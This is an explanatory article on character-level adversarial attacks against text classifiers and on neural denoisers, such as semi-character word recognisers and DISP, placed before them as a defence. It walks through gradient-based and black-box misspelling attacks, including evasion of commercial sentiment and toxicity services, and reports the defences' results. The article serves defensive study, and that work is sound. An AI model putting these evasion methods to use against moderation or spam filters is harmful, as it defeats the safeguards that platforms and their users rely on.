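# Neural denoisers as a defence against character-level attacks on text classifiers, and their limits

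## Character-level attacks and the idea of restoring text before classifying it

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as spam or not spam, toxic or harmless, or favourable or unfavourable for a film review. Many classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples. In a character-level attack, someone changes the label such a classifier assigns by altering one or two letters, even though a human reader would still understand the text the same way. One defence puts a second neural network, called a denoiser, in front of the classifier. The denoiser takes text that may be corrupted and outputs its best guess at the original, and the classifier labels that guess instead of the raw input.

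*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of a one-line film review, "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness", which a sentiment classifier correctly labels positive. Swapping two letters, so that "beautiful" becomes "beuatiful", turns the label negative, and so does dropping the "o" from "downbeat". A denoiser placed before the classifier restores "beautiful", and the label returns to positive. The misspellings don't change what the review means, and people can tell. In a small human check of 50 attacked reviews, all of which had fooled a classifier, Pruthi and colleagues found that 48 kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews.

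### Four edits and a way to count them

The basic character-level attacks insert a character, delete one, substitute one for another, or swap two neighbours. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) illustrates these edits with the word "Team", which becomes "Tezam", "Tem", "Texm" and "Taem" respectively. The result is usually not a word, but in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019), an insertion turns "best" into "beast" and a swap turns it into "bets". A spelling checker that only looks words up in a dictionary will pass both.

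Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. The distance from "Hello" to "Helo" is 1. The distance from "Hello" to "Haloo" is 2, because "e" becomes "a" and the second "l" becomes "o". One edit isn't enough, since a single insertion or deletion would change the length and a single substitution would fix only one of the two differences. For longer strings, the distance can be calculated one character at a time. If both strings begin with the same character, removing it from each leaves the distance unchanged. If they don't, the distance is 1 plus the smallest of the three distances found by removing the first character of one string, of the other, or of both. When one string runs out, the remaining distance is the number of characters left in the other.

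Swaps aren't on that list, so a swap counts as two edits. "Beuatiful" is therefore at distance 2 from "beautiful" after a single swap. Some papers, including *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019), use a variant of the distance that counts a swap as one operation. The "1-character attack" of Pruthi and colleagues also includes swaps. Anyone comparing results across papers should first check how each one counts swaps, since budgets described in the same words can differ.

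An attacker limited to one or two edits still has many strings to choose from. A string of n characters has n positions to overwrite and n + 1 gaps to fill, and each of these 2n + 1 slots can take any symbol of the alphabet or be left empty. With an alphabet of m symbols, that makes at most (m + 1)(2n + 1) strings within one edit. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) extends this bound to more edits. The film review has 60 characters. Ignoring capitals and allowing 26 letters, the space and the comma, the bound is 29 × 121 = 3,509 strings for one edit and over 12 million for two. An attacker can try every string within one edit, but needs a search method for two.

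### What a typo does to the classifier's input

Neural networks work on numbers, so a tokeniser first cuts the text into units from a fixed vocabulary. In older classifiers the units were whole words, and all strings outside the vocabulary shared a single "unknown" entry. There are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings, as Gao and colleagues point out, and a typical dictionary holds no more than 50,000 words. Almost any misspelling an attacker introduces therefore becomes "unknown", which in effect erases the word.

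BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, uses subword tokenisation instead, as do most of its successors. The vocabulary holds common words and fragments, and the tokeniser builds any missing word from the longest pieces that fit. This works well for "communicates", which becomes "communicate" and "s", but badly for typos. In an example from *Noisy Text Data* (2020), the misspelling "natuee" (for "nature") splits into "nat", "ue" and "e", none of which relates to nature. In *LiteToken* (2026), "asssembly" becomes "ass" and "sembly".

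Pruthi and colleagues found that when an attacker chooses the typo, classifiers that replace a misspelled word with a blank lose less accuracy than those that keep fragments of it, even though the fragments preserve some of the word. A word-level classifier turns nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" into the same input, so an attacker who fails with one has failed with nearly all of them. With subwords or single characters, each misspelling produces a different input and gives the attacker another chance. The cleanest comparison uses one type of recurrent network (a network that processes text in sequence) on the same film reviews. One chosen edit per review reduced its accuracy from 79.2% to 58.6% when its units were words, and from 70.3% to 32.6% when they were characters. BERT, which uses subwords, fell from 90.3% to 45.8%.

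*TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers, found that those that keep whole words as single tokens tended to handle noise worse than those with smaller units, because one wrong character breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. This can be consistent with the earlier finding, because the noise in *TokSuite* imitates ordinary accidents, such as keyboard slips and scanning errors, rather than a deliberate search for the most damaging error. Whole-word tokenisers can do worse on average under such noise even if a large supply of distinct inputs helps an attacker who searches through them.

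The same distinction matters for newer models, which cope with ordinary typos much better than BERT's generation did. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that artificial misspellings caused a 33% loss of text classification accuracy for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reviews studies in which GPT-4 held up best of the models tested and came close to human readers. In the *LiteToken* experiments, typos like "asssembly" lowered the performance of two Qwen-3 models by only 1.78% and 0.98%. The GPT-4 and Qwen-3 results are reassuring about accidental typos, but they don't show what a determined attacker could do.

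The effect of a typo also depends heavily on which word it is in. *Adv-BERT* (2020) put one typo into each review in a sentiment test. BERT's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 91.7% when the typo was in the word with the least influence on the output, to 86.1% when it was in a random word, and to 69.0% when it was in the most influential word. Much of an attack's strength therefore comes from finding the right word, and how well an attacker can do that depends on what they know about the classifier.

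### What the attacker knows

An attacker who has the classifier's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can compute where it is weakest. Researchers call this a white-box attack. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, do it with gradients. Let J be the loss, a number that is large when the classifier's output is far from the correct label. The gradient gives, for every position in the text and every letter of the alphabet, an estimate of how J would respond to a little more of that letter there. The estimated gain from replacing letter a with letter b at one position is then

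∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a),

and the attacker picks the replacement with the largest value. One forward and one backward pass through the network rank every possible substitution, where trial and error would need a separate run for each. In one of their examples, "mood" becomes "mooP" in a news item about Soweto, and the label moves from World, at 57% confidence, to Science/Technology, at 95%. With permission to change up to a tenth of the characters, the attack fooled a character-level news classifier on more than 90% of items, even when only wrong answers with at least 90% confidence counted.

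Most attackers don't have the classifier's weights. A commercial moderation service, for example, returns only a label and a confidence score, and an attack that relies on these outputs alone is called a black-box attack. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) deletes each word of an important sentence in turn and measures how far the confidence in the correct label drops. It starts with the word whose deletion causes the largest drop and tries several changes to it, such as inserting a space, removing a letter, swapping two letters, or substituting a look-alike character like "0" for "o". (It also tries near-synonyms, which goes beyond character-level attack.) It keeps the change that lowers the confidence most, then moves to the next word, until the label changes or the text differs too much from the original. Against the sentiment services of Amazon and Microsoft, the attack succeeded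 on 100% of long film reviews after changing 1.2% and 5.7% of the words respectively. In a separate test on classifiers that Li and colleagues had trained themselves, changing a random 10% of the words in the same kind of review succeeded at most 2.7% of the time.

An attacker with no access to the target, not even to its outputs, can still train another classifier, attack that, and send the resulting texts to the target in the hope that they fool it too. This is called transfer. Short film reviews that Li and colleagues built to fool their own simple classifier also fooled Microsoft's service 39.5% of the time, though this was their best result on sentiment and some pairings were below 15%. Gao and colleagues report stronger transfer, with accuracy falling from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. Their source and target classifiers were variants of one architecture, which probably explains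 much of the difference.

A denoiser complicates all three cases, because an attacker may know everything about the classifier without knowing anything about the denoiser in front of it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack around it.

### From spam filters to word recognisers

Spammers were disguising words by hand long before anyone automated it. In *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model* (2005), Lee and Ng collected examples from real emails, including "v1@gra" and "mort gage". They also built a hidden Markov model that is recognisably an early denoiser. It treats the letters the sender meant as a hidden sequence and the letters on the screen as a noisy version of it, then looks for the most probable hidden sequence. They built it from an English dictionary and 160 lines of spam that they had corrected by hand. On fresh spam, it restored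 796 of 849 obfuscated words, or 93.8%.

Others in spam filtering also proposed restoring text before classifying it, well before neural models were used for the restoring. *A Suffix Tree Approach to Email Filtering* recommends mapping disguised words such as "medica.tions" back to real ones before filtering, arguing that matching a whole word is better than matching part of it. In *WordAdjust*, Sørensen and Larsen (2008) built a program that does this before passing email to SpamAssassin, a widely used spam filter.

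Around 2018, attacks became automated. HotFlip, TextBugger and DeepWordBug (the program of Gao and colleagues) showed that software could quickly find large numbers of typos that mislead neural classifiers. Spelling correctors were a natural first defence, but their results were mixed. Gao and colleagues placed an off-the-shelf autocorrector before a news classifier with a normal accuracy of 88.45%. Swapping letters cut accuracy to 14.77%, and the corrector restored it to 77.34%. When the attack deleted two letters from each chosen word, the corrector restored accuracy to only 33.67%, not far above guessing among four topics.

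General-purpose correctors also make poor use of context, which is often needed to correct deliberate misspellings. For example, "stupd" could be "stupid" or "stud". Gong and colleagues cite a sentence that Google's Perspective service scored as 86% toxic with the word "stupid" and 8% with "stup*d". Their corrector listed the dictionary words nearest to the misspelling and chose the one whose meaning best fit the surrounding words. It restored 84.0% of the misspelt words in a set of toxic comments, compared with 32.3% to 71.3% for three general-purpose tools.

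Later in 2019, Pruthi and colleagues trained a neural word recogniser specifically to undo misspellings, using the letters of each word and the words around it. The classifier received only the recogniser's output. Most work on neural denoisers builds on this approach. Zhou and colleagues proposed a related design the same year, with one network to flag suspicious words and another to replace them. For a while, these defences looked strong enough that interest in character-level attacks faded. Abad Rocamora and colleagues revived it in 2024 by arguing that the defences' strength depended on unrealistic limits on the attacker.

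### The defended pipeline and how to score it

The denoiser W takes the incoming text x and outputs W(x). The downstream classifier C takes W(x) and outputs the label C(W(x)). Together, W and C form the defended pipeline. In the film review, x contains "beuatiful", W(x) contains "beautiful", and C(W(x)) is "positive".

Keeping W and C separate has two attractions. First, W can learn without task labels, such as whether a review is positive or negative, because it can be trained on artificially corrupted text with the clean original as the right answer. This let Pruthi and colleagues add 54,000 film reviews from a second collection to the 8,544 in their main one. Second, a single W can serve many classifiers without any of them being retrained. This is well supported for classifiers that handle similar text, since Pruthi and colleagues put their recognisers in front of sentiment classifiers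 with four different input formats. Their experiments leave untested whether one W can be shared across different kinds of text, because they trained the recognisers again when they moved from film reviews to a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

W processes every input, including unmodified ones, and can turn a correctly spelt word into a wrong one. A defended pipeline therefore needs at least two scores. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that it labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs that it still labels correctly after a particular attack is run on each one. Many papers on attacks also report the attack success rate, which is, of the inputs originally labelled correctly, the share whose label the attack changes.

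Accuracy under attack and attack success rate are easy to confuse. If a pipeline labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly and an attack flips 45 of those, its clean accuracy is 90%, its accuracy under attack is 45%, and the attack success rate is 50%. If a worse pipeline labels only 60 correctly and the attack flips 15, its accuracy under attack is also 45%, but the attack success rate is 25%, because the attack flipped 15 of 60 correct labels rather than 45 of 90. A pipeline can therefore have a low attack success rate and still be too inaccurate to be useful.

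Both figures also depend on the attack used, and a weak attack makes any defence look good. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every change the attacker is allowed to make. It is a stricter measure and much harder to compute.

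## Training a word recogniser to undo misspellings

The denoiser that Pruthi and colleagues placed in front of their classifiers in 2019 is a word recogniser, a network that reads a sentence and predicts the intended word at each position from a fixed list. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) retrained it as a baseline for their own defence in *Robust Encodings*, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked it again in 2024. Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues (2016) had introduced the network's design in *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network*, as a spelling corrector that could cope with jumbled letters. Pruthi and colleagues trained it on a different mix of errors, gave it a way to handle rare words, and tested it against an attacker.

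### What readers need from a word

The design is based on the claim that people can read a word with its letters out of order as long as the first and last are in place. The claim spread online in September 2003 in a text that began "Aoccdrnig to a rscheearch at Cmabrigde Uinervtisy". The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge knew of no such research there. It traced the idea to a 1976 doctoral thesis by Graham Rawlinson at Nottingham and judged it only partly true. In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) measured how much swapped letters slowed thirty students' reading. The students read normal sentences at 255 words a minute, and slowed to 227 when the swapped letters were inside the words, 189 when they were at the ends, and 163 when they were at the beginnings.

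Jumbling the middle letters of a word slows readers down, but much less than jumbling the first or last letters. Sakaguchi and colleagues designed their network's input around this difference. It keeps the first and last letters of each word and discards the order of the letters between them, which is why they call the network semi-character.

### Encoding "beautiful" by hand

The encoding turns each word into three blocks of numbers. The first block has one slot for every character in the alphabet, with a 1 in the slot for the word's first letter and 0 everywhere else. The last block does the same for the last letter. The middle block counts how often each character occurs among the inner letters, regardless of order. Pruthi and colleagues used an alphabet of 66 characters (letters, digits and punctuation), so each word became 3 × 66 = 198 numbers, nearly all of them zero.

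In "beautiful", the first letter is b, the last is l, and the inner letters are e, a, u, t, i, f and u. The table shows the encodings of the correct word and one misspelling of each basic kind.

| Text | First | Count of inner letters | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| beautiful | b | a 1, e 1, f 1, i 1, t 1, u 2 | l |
| beuatiful (swap) | b | a 1, e 1, f 1, i 1, t 1, u 2 | l |
| beautful (drop) | b | a 1, e 1, f 1, t 1, u 2 | l |
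| beautigful (add) | b | a 1, e 1, f 1, g 1, i 1, t 1, u 2 | l |
| beautoful (keyboard slip) | b | a 1, e 1, f 1, o 1, t 1, u 2 | l |

The first two rows are identical, so the network receives the same input for "beuatiful" as for "beautiful", and no training could make it treat them differently. The same is true of all 2,520 distinct orders of the seven inner letters.

A deletion does change the vector. In "beautful", the count for i falls from 1 to 0, and the network has to learn to map the altered vector to "beautiful". An added letter raises one count by 1, and a substitution lowers one count and raises another. The encoding still removes some of the attacker's options, because it does not record where inside the word the edit was made. Adding one letter inside "beautiful" can produce 201 different strings but only 26 different vectors, one for each letter of the alphabet.

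A drawback is that some real words also share an encoding, such as "form" and "from", or "there" and "three". An extreme case on the MRC unit's page is the sentence "The sprehas had ponits and patles", which could be about sherpas with pitons and plates, shapers with points and pleats, or seraphs with pintos and petals. The network receives the same numbers for all three readings.

Such collisions are rare in English. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* found 1,372 colliding words among the roughly 1.09 million distinct words of the British National Corpus, or about 0.12%. Some are very common, though, and colliding words appear in about 2.5 million of the corpus's sentences. To test whether context can separate them, Sperduti and Moreo hid the word in each of those sentences and compared BERT's scores for the candidates. The correct word scored highest 96.58% of the time, but the rate varied from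 word to word. It was 99.7% for "form" and only 39.1% for "spectre", which was confused with "sceptre". The text around the hidden word was clean in this test, so accuracy would probably be lower if the neighbouring words were misspelt too.

### From vectors to words

A bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory) then reads the sequence of vectors. An LSTM is a recurrent network with a memory, c, that it updates at each word. At word n it takes the new vector x(n) and its own previous output h(n−1), and computes

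c(n) = f(n) ⊙ c(n−1) + i(n) ⊙ g(n)

h(n) = o(n) ⊙ tanh c(n)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The terms f, i and o are gates, lists of numbers between 0 and 1. Where f is near 0, the network wipes that entry of its memory, and where f is near 1 it keeps it. The gate i controls how much of the new content g goes in, and o controls how much of the memory reaches the output. The network computes each gate from x(n) and h(n−1) with weights that it learns in training.

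The equations in Sakaguchi and colleagues' paper describe a network that reads only from left to right. Pruthi and colleagues used a bidirectional version, which adds a second LSTM that reads from right to left and combines the two outputs, because the words that help identify an unclear word may come after it as well as before it.

To choose a word, the network gives every entry v in its vocabulary a score, the product of a learned weight vector w(v) with the output h(n), and converts the scores into probabilities:

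P(v) = exp(w(v) · h(n)) / Σ exp(w(u) · h(n)),

with the sum running over all words u in the vocabulary. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −ln P(correct word). If the network gives "beautiful" a probability of 0.9 when that is the right answer, the loss is about 0.11. If it gives 0.1, the loss is about 2.3.

The network can be very small. Sakaguchi and colleagues got 98.96% of jumbled words right with 650 units in the LSTM and 98.48% with only 50, and the smaller model's file was about 2 megabytes. Pruthi and colleagues also used 50 units.

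Sakaguchi and colleagues trained separate networks for three kinds of noise, and the results follow from the encoding. The networks restored 98.96% of words with jumbled inner letters, 96.70% of words with an added letter, and 85.74% of words with a missing one. Enchant, a widely used spelling checker, restored 57.15%, 88.54% and 37.01%. Deletions are hardest to undo because they remove information. "Mss" could be "mess", "mass" or "miss", and "place" without its l is "pace", another real word. The surrounding words don't always help, since "a total mess" and "a total mass" are both good English, as are "at the right place" and "at the right pace".

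### The training noise

To make the training pairs, Pruthi and colleagues went through their film reviews and applied one of four errors to each word:

- swap two neighbouring inner letters
- drop an inner letter
- add a letter inside the word
- replace an inner letter with one next to it on a QWERTY keyboard

"A triumph, relentless and beautiful" might become "A trimph, relentkess and beuatiful".

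An example in the code released with *Combating Adversarial Misspellings* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) shows the trained recogniser turning "nicset atcing I have ever witsesed" into "nicest acting i have ever witnessed". The first two misspellings only swap inner letters, which doesn't change how the words are encoded for the network. The encoding of "witsesed" differs from that of "witnessed" by a single missing n. The output is in lower case, so any information the capitals carried is lost.

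Random noise like this only roughly imitates how people misspell. Jayanthi, Pruthi and Neubig (2020), who built the *NeuSpell* toolkit of spelling correctors, compared random noise with noise modelled on real misspellings, drawn partly from search engine logs. They trained the semi-character network on each kind and tested it on essays by learners of English. It corrected 64.2% of the misspelt words after training on random noise and 76.0% after training on realistic noise.

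Despite this gain, the share of all words that came out right barely changed, from 96.1% to 95.9%. Only 6.8% of the words in those essays were misspelt, so the network trained on realistic noise must have offset its extra corrections by spoiling more correct words, roughly 2.5 in every 100 words of text compared with 1.5. Both measures therefore matter when most of the input is expected to be clean. An attacker has no reason to imitate ordinary mistakes, so the best training noise for a spelling corrector may not be the best for a defence.

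### Words outside the vocabulary

The recogniser can only output words on its list. Pruthi and colleagues limited the list to 10,000 words, although their main collection of reviews contains over 16,000. For any other word, the network is supposed to predict "unknown", and attackers can target these rare words. Pruthi and colleagues thought earlier tests had understated this problem, because Sakaguchi and colleagues had scored their network only on words in its vocabulary. A recogniser with a vocabulary of only a few words could score 100% on such a test.

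What should the denoiser output when the network predicts "unknown"? Suppose a review contains "lugubrous", for "lugubrious", and the correct word is not among the 10,000. Pruthi and colleagues tried three fallbacks:

- **Pass-through** leaves the text as it is, so the classifier receives "lugubrous". This is right for a correctly spelt rare word or a name, but it also lets the attacker's misspelling through.
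- **Neutral word** replaces it with "a", which is about equally common in favourable and unfavourable reviews. The misspelling is gone, and so is whatever the word contributed.
- **Background model** hands the word to a second recogniser with a vocabulary of 78,470 words, trained on the larger collection of film reviews. It may be able to restore "lugubrious".

They tested all three on reviews with an error in every word of four or more letters, except very common words. The table gives the word error rate, the percentage of words that the denoiser outputs wrongly. "Mixed" means that each word received one of the four types of error, chosen at random. After the Deadline, an open-source corrector that makes some use of context, was the best free corrector they had found.

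| Denoiser | Swap | Drop | Add | Keyboard | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the Deadline | 7.2 | 12.6 | 13.3 | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| Background model alone | 6.3 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 9.8 | 8.7 |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 8.5 | 10.5 | 10.7 | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 8.7 | 10.9 | 10.8 | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| Recogniser, background model | 5.4 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 6.9 |

With pass-through or the neutral word, the recogniser is only slightly better than the off-the-shelf tool on mixed errors, and clearly worse on keyboard slips. Limited vocabulary could account for about half of the 10.2% error rate, since 5.25% of the words in the test reviews never occur in the training reviews. Adding the background model cuts the error rate by about a third, to 6.9%.

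Combining a small recogniser for the domain's common words with a large one for the rest works better than using either alone. Using only the large model would be simpler, but its error rate is 8.7%. It has to choose from nearly eight times as many words, and it learned their frequencies from a different collection of text.

An inner swap doesn't change the encoding, so the recogniser makes the same predictions for a swapped review as for the original. The neutral fallback's output doesn't depend on how the unknown word was spelt, so with this fallback the recogniser gets about 8.7% of words wrong on clean text, just as it does on swapped text.

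### The rules of the attack

In the tests on classifiers, the attacker could make the same four kinds of edit that Pruthi and colleagues had used for training. The attacker could not change the first or last letter of a word, and could not edit stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "its") or words of fewer than four letters. An attack with two edits had to make them in different words. TextAttack, a software library of published attacks, implements the same rules.

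In the review "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness", five of the nine words are open to attack. The rules allow 27 swaps, 32 drops and up to 962 additions, plus keyboard slips. The one-edit attack tries each of these edits until one changes the predicted label. Because the search is exhaustive, accuracy under this attack is also the robust accuracy under these rules.

Jones and colleagues estimate that an average review has about 5 million two-edit variants, under slightly wider rules, so Pruthi and colleagues used a greedy search instead of trying every pair. They kept the single edit that lowered the classifier's confidence the most, then tried every permitted edit in the remaining words. This search can miss a damaging pair of edits, so the two-edit accuracies are upper limits.

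The rationale for the rules is that people can still read the altered text, which reading research supports better for swaps than for substitutions. Rayner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which replacing inner letters with dissimilar ones ("prkylem" for "problem") tripled reading time. That matters less when only one or two words in a review are affected, and the human check by Pruthi and colleagues suggests that the meaning almost always survived. But the rules also protect the defence by keeping the attacker away from the letters on which the encoding relies most, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues later found that the defence collapses without these rules.

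### Results on film reviews

The main test was deciding whether a sentence from a film review is favourable. The table gives the percentage of reviews that BERT labelled correctly when the attacker could use any of the four edits.

| Defence for BERT | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Data augmentation | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
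| After the Deadline | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recogniser, background model | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

One character edit per review lowers undefended BERT's accuracy to below the 50% expected from random guessing, and two edits lower it to about 25%. With the neutral-word recogniser in front of BERT, accuracy is 75.0% after one edit and 68.0% after two, but accuracy on clean reviews falls by 2 points.

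The second and third rows show attempts to harden BERT itself. For data augmentation, Pruthi and colleagues added to the training set an equal number of reviews with one random edit. For adversarial training, they added reviews that fooled the current classifier, trained it further, and repeated the process with newly found attacks until it stopped improving. Neither helped much, and three of the four accuracies under attack are lower than with no defence. The classifiers fitted the attacked reviews they had trained on but didn't cope with attacks on new words. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that the correct word is a more direct training signal than the correct sentiment. A recogniser is given an answer for every word in a review, whereas a classifier is given one label for the whole review. The adversarial training result applies only to their version of the method, which Abad Rocamora and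 colleagues later made much more effective by training with a stronger attack.

Most of the recogniser's advantage over After the Deadline comes from its fallback, the rule for handling words it doesn't know. With pass-through, which leaves those words unchanged, the recogniser is only 1 point better against one edit and 3.5 points better against two.

The neutral word also beats the background model, despite a higher word error rate (10.6% against 6.9%), because it leaves the attacker fewer distinct inputs to try on the classifier. On BERT alone, the lead is too small to prove much. All eight accuracies under attack in the last four rows are whole or half percentages, as they would be in a test on 200 reviews, and the released code has an option for testing on that number. If that is how Pruthi and colleagues got them, each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The ordering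 is more believable because it also appeared with the three other classifiers they tested. The main result, a gain of 29 points against one edit, is too large for a margin of that size to explain.

BERT with the neutral fallback scored 88.3% against swaps, the same as its clean accuracy, as expected from the encoding. It scored 81.1% against drops, 78.8% against keyboard slips and 78.0% against additions. Sakaguchi and colleagues had the most trouble with drops, but they tested random misspellings. An attacker can choose the edit, and there are far more possible additions than drops. "Beautiful" has 26 distinguishable additions and only six distinguishable drops, so an addition is more likely to get through even if each one is easier to undo.

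The recogniser helps some classifiers more than others. Against one edit, the neutral fallback raised the accuracy of a character-level recurrent network from 32.6% to 55.2%, but that of a word-level one only from 58.6% to 63.2%. The word-level classifier had less to gain because it already treated most misspellings as "unknown". The defence helps most with classifiers like BERT, which are accurate on clean text but easily fooled by attacks.

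### Results on paraphrases

Pruthi and colleagues also tried a different task, deciding whether two sentences from news articles mean the same thing. They retrained the recogniser on this material and tested 200 pairs. They didn't train a background model, since the other two fallbacks worked well.

| Defence for BERT | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 60.0 | 31.0 |
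| After the Deadline | 89.9 | 75.8 | 61.6 |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 89.0 | 84.5 | 81.5 |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 84.0 | 82.5 | 82.5 |

Here the recogniser with either fallback does far better than After the Deadline, and the attacks have very little effect. Falling back to the neutral word lowers the score on clean text by 5 points, a larger drop than on film reviews. News is full of names, which are often outside the vocabulary, and the denoiser replaced some correctly spelt ones with "a". Removing a director's name from a favourable film review usually leaves it favourable, but removing the names from two news sentences that differ only in who did something makes them identical.

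For this task, pass-through looks like the better choice. It doesn't reduce accuracy on clean text, and against two edits it trails the neutral word by only 1 point, or two pairs out of 200. A builder therefore has to choose the fallback for each task, based on how much the task depends on rare words.

In 2020, Jayanthi and colleagues added ELMo, a language model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text, to the semi-character network to help it use context better. They then repeated the film-review attacks on the recurrent classifiers and compared the results with those of the 2019 pass-through recogniser. With the whole-word classifier, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 64.0% against one edit and from 52.4% to 58.0% against two. Accuracy hardly changed with the character-level classifier, going from 51.6% to 51.5% against one edit and from 39.8% to 41.0% against two.

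## Choosing a denoiser that reads context

On film reviews, a language model added little to the word recogniser, probably because most misspellings aren't real words and their letters are usually enough to identify the original. Context matters more when the alteration produces another real word. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos, 2020) gives the example of "duck", which is a bird in "the duck is swimming" and a disguised obscenity in "suck my duck". A denoiser that uses only the word's letters must give the same answer in both sentences, so it will get one of them wrong.

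Bayes' rule shows how to combine the evidence from spelling with the evidence from context. For an observed string s and a candidate word w,

P(w | s, context) ∝ P(s | w) × P(w | context)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". P(s | w) is the probability that someone who means w writes s, and P(w | context) measures how well w fits the surrounding words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who mean the bird write "duck" 99 times in 100 and people who mean the obscenity write "duck" once in 100. The spelling then favours the bird by 99 to 1. If the words "suck my" favour the obscenity by 1,000 to 1, the obscenity is still about ten times as likely.

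*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many corrupted words can be restored from spelling alone. Its correction method replaces each suspicious word with the most common dictionary word within two edits, which restores 67.0% of corrupted words.

Such a rule can fail on an attacked film review from Zhou and colleagues, in which the favourable "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior" becomes "a painfulily funtny ode to gbad behavior". "Had" is more common than "bad" and only two edits from "gbad", so the rule would produce "ode to had behavior". The semi-character encoding doesn't help much here either, because the stray g is now the first letter.

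### Predicting clean words from noisy ones

Kurita and colleagues built a contextual denoising autoencoder for toxic comments. A denoising autoencoder is a network that learns to recover the clean version of a noisy input. This one processes the letters of each word with a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors along the word, so a detector for "bad" can also respond to "gbad". A Transformer, the type of network behind BERT, then combines the results for all the words in the text. For each position, the autoencoder outputs a probability for every word in the vocabulary.

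For the training pairs, Kurita and colleagues took text from the web and from online comments and corrupted 70% of the words in one of three ways:

- scrambling the inner letters
- replacing some letters with homoglyphs, such as the Greek α for a
- replacing the word with the nearest other word in a dictionary

They also hid 10% of the words completely, so the network had to learn to fill gaps from context. The loss is the cross-entropy of the correct word, as for the word recogniser. Web text has so many distinct words that computing every probability at every step would take too long, so they estimated the total from a random sample of words.

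The builder of such a denoiser has to guess the kinds of corruption in advance, but not which words an attacker will disguise, because the denoiser learns to undo corruption in any word. Training a classifier directly on attacked comments works best with the attacker's list of target words, which the attacker can change at any time. Kurita and colleagues' own attack corrupted words from a list of 50,000 associated with toxicity.

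In the experiments, the downstream classifier received the denoiser's internal representation of each word, alongside ordinary word vectors, instead of restored text. This avoids committing to a single guess for each word, but a builder has to train the classifier to accept the new input and can't put the denoiser in front of a commercial service that only takes text.

The main measure was recall, the share of toxic comments that a classifier catches. On Wikipedia comments, character corruption lowered recall from 91.4% to 60.8% for BERT and from 89.4% to 64.2% for the classifier with the denoiser. The denoiser's 3.4-point lead on corrupted comments is small, and it shrank to 0.9 points when both classifiers also trained on corrupted comments. On a second test set, of 860 tweets, its lead was about ten tweets.

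BERT is a stronger classifier to begin with, so this comparison may understate what the denoiser contributes. A similar classifier that used only the ordinary word vectors caught 48.5% of toxic comments when the attack combined character corruption with harmless phrases added at the end. Adding the denoiser's numbers raised this to 59.7%, while recall on unattacked comments fell only from 90.2% to 89.4%.

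The added phrases hurt the denoiser's classifier more than they hurt BERT. When the attack only added phrases, the denoiser's classifier had a recall of 81.0%, compared with 88.2% for BERT. Averaging the two classifiers' probabilities raised recall under the combined attack to 72.5%, from about 60% for either one. But the F1 score, which also counts false alarms, didn't improve, so averaging also flagged more harmless comments.

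In the film review, both the letters and the phrase "ode to … behavior" suggest "bad". The trained network may still miss it, because its training noise adds a letter to the front of a word only when the result is another dictionary word.

### Flagging suspicious words and replacing them

DISP, designed by Zhou and colleagues, has a separate step for deciding which words to change. A first BERT model, the discriminator, processes the whole text and estimates how likely it is that each token was altered. It is trained on texts with random misspellings and word substitutions, with each token labelled "altered" or "unaltered". The loss is again cross-entropy.

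For each flagged token, a second BERT model receives the two tokens on either side, with a blank in the middle. It doesn't output a word. Instead it estimates the missing word's embedding, a list of 300 numbers that represents a word's meaning and places similar words close together. If e is the estimate and v the true embedding, training minimises the mean squared error,

(1/300) Σ (e(i) − v(i))²

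with the sum running over the 300 numbers. DISP then looks up the word whose stored embedding is nearest to e. Checking every word would be slow, so it searches a graph that links neighbouring words, and the search time grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

This assumes that a word of similar meaning is good enough for the classifier. It worked for a misspelling of "original", which DISP replaced with "imaginative". It failed on the sentence about bad behaviour, where DISP flagged all three misspelt words but replaced them with "painfully", "silly" and "one". The classifier labelled the result, "a painfully silly ode to one behavior", as negative.

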